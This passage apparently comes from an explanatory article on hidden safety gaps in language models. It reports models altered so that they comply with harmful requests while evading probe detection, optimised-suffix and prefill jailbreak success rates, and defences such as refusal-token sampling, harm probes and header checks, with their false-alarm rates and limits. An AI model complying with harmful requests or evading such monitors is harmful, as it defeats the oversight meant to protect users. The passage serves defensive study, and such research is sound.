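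Random changes of the same size produced harmful replies at most 12% of the time. A probe trained on the original models' activations failed to distinguish the altered models from the originals. An attack through the prompt alone could also exploit the weakness, since an optimised suffix worked on 52% of requests to the altered Llama and 16% to the original.

The training also kept the altered models' next-token probabilities close to those of the originals, so measuring refusal tokens on plain requests probably would not have revealed the difference. Jiang and colleagues did not measure residual refusal probability under attack, so it is unknown whether that measurement would have worked better.

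They present their models as proof that the gap is possible, not that it is common. In a survey of four released chat models, none showed a large gap. However, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, complied with 16 of 60 prompts after a targeted internal change, compared with 8 after a random one.

### A useful signal in an unsafe model

A suppressed safety disposition would give defenders a signal to amplify, which would be easier than creating one. The signal would depend on the harm in a request rather than on any one attack. Until defenders amplified it, however, it would offer no protection.

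Even a small probability left on refusal tokens could then stop many attacks. Suppose the software privately samples 20 first tokens and blocks the reply if any of them opens a refusal. If attacks leave 3.85% of the probability on refusal tokens, the software would block 54% of them. But if harmless requests in the same wrapper put 1% on those tokens, it would also block 18% of those requests. The gap between these two rates shrinks as the remaining probability gets closer to noise.

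Monitoring the model's recognition of harm may work better. Because a prefill can't alter activations on the request, Kwon's probe detected harmful requests from its own benchmark equally well with and without the attack. But its average score fell from 0.97 to 0.49 on harmful requests from another test set. Training on more varied harmful requests raised the scores but increased false alarms on harmless look-alikes from 12% to 64%.

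All these defences depend on the attacker not controlling the software. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who runs an open model can switch off their assistant-header checks, and that a working check may still let a few harmful tokens through before it stops the reply. In both cases, the model has already begun to comply.
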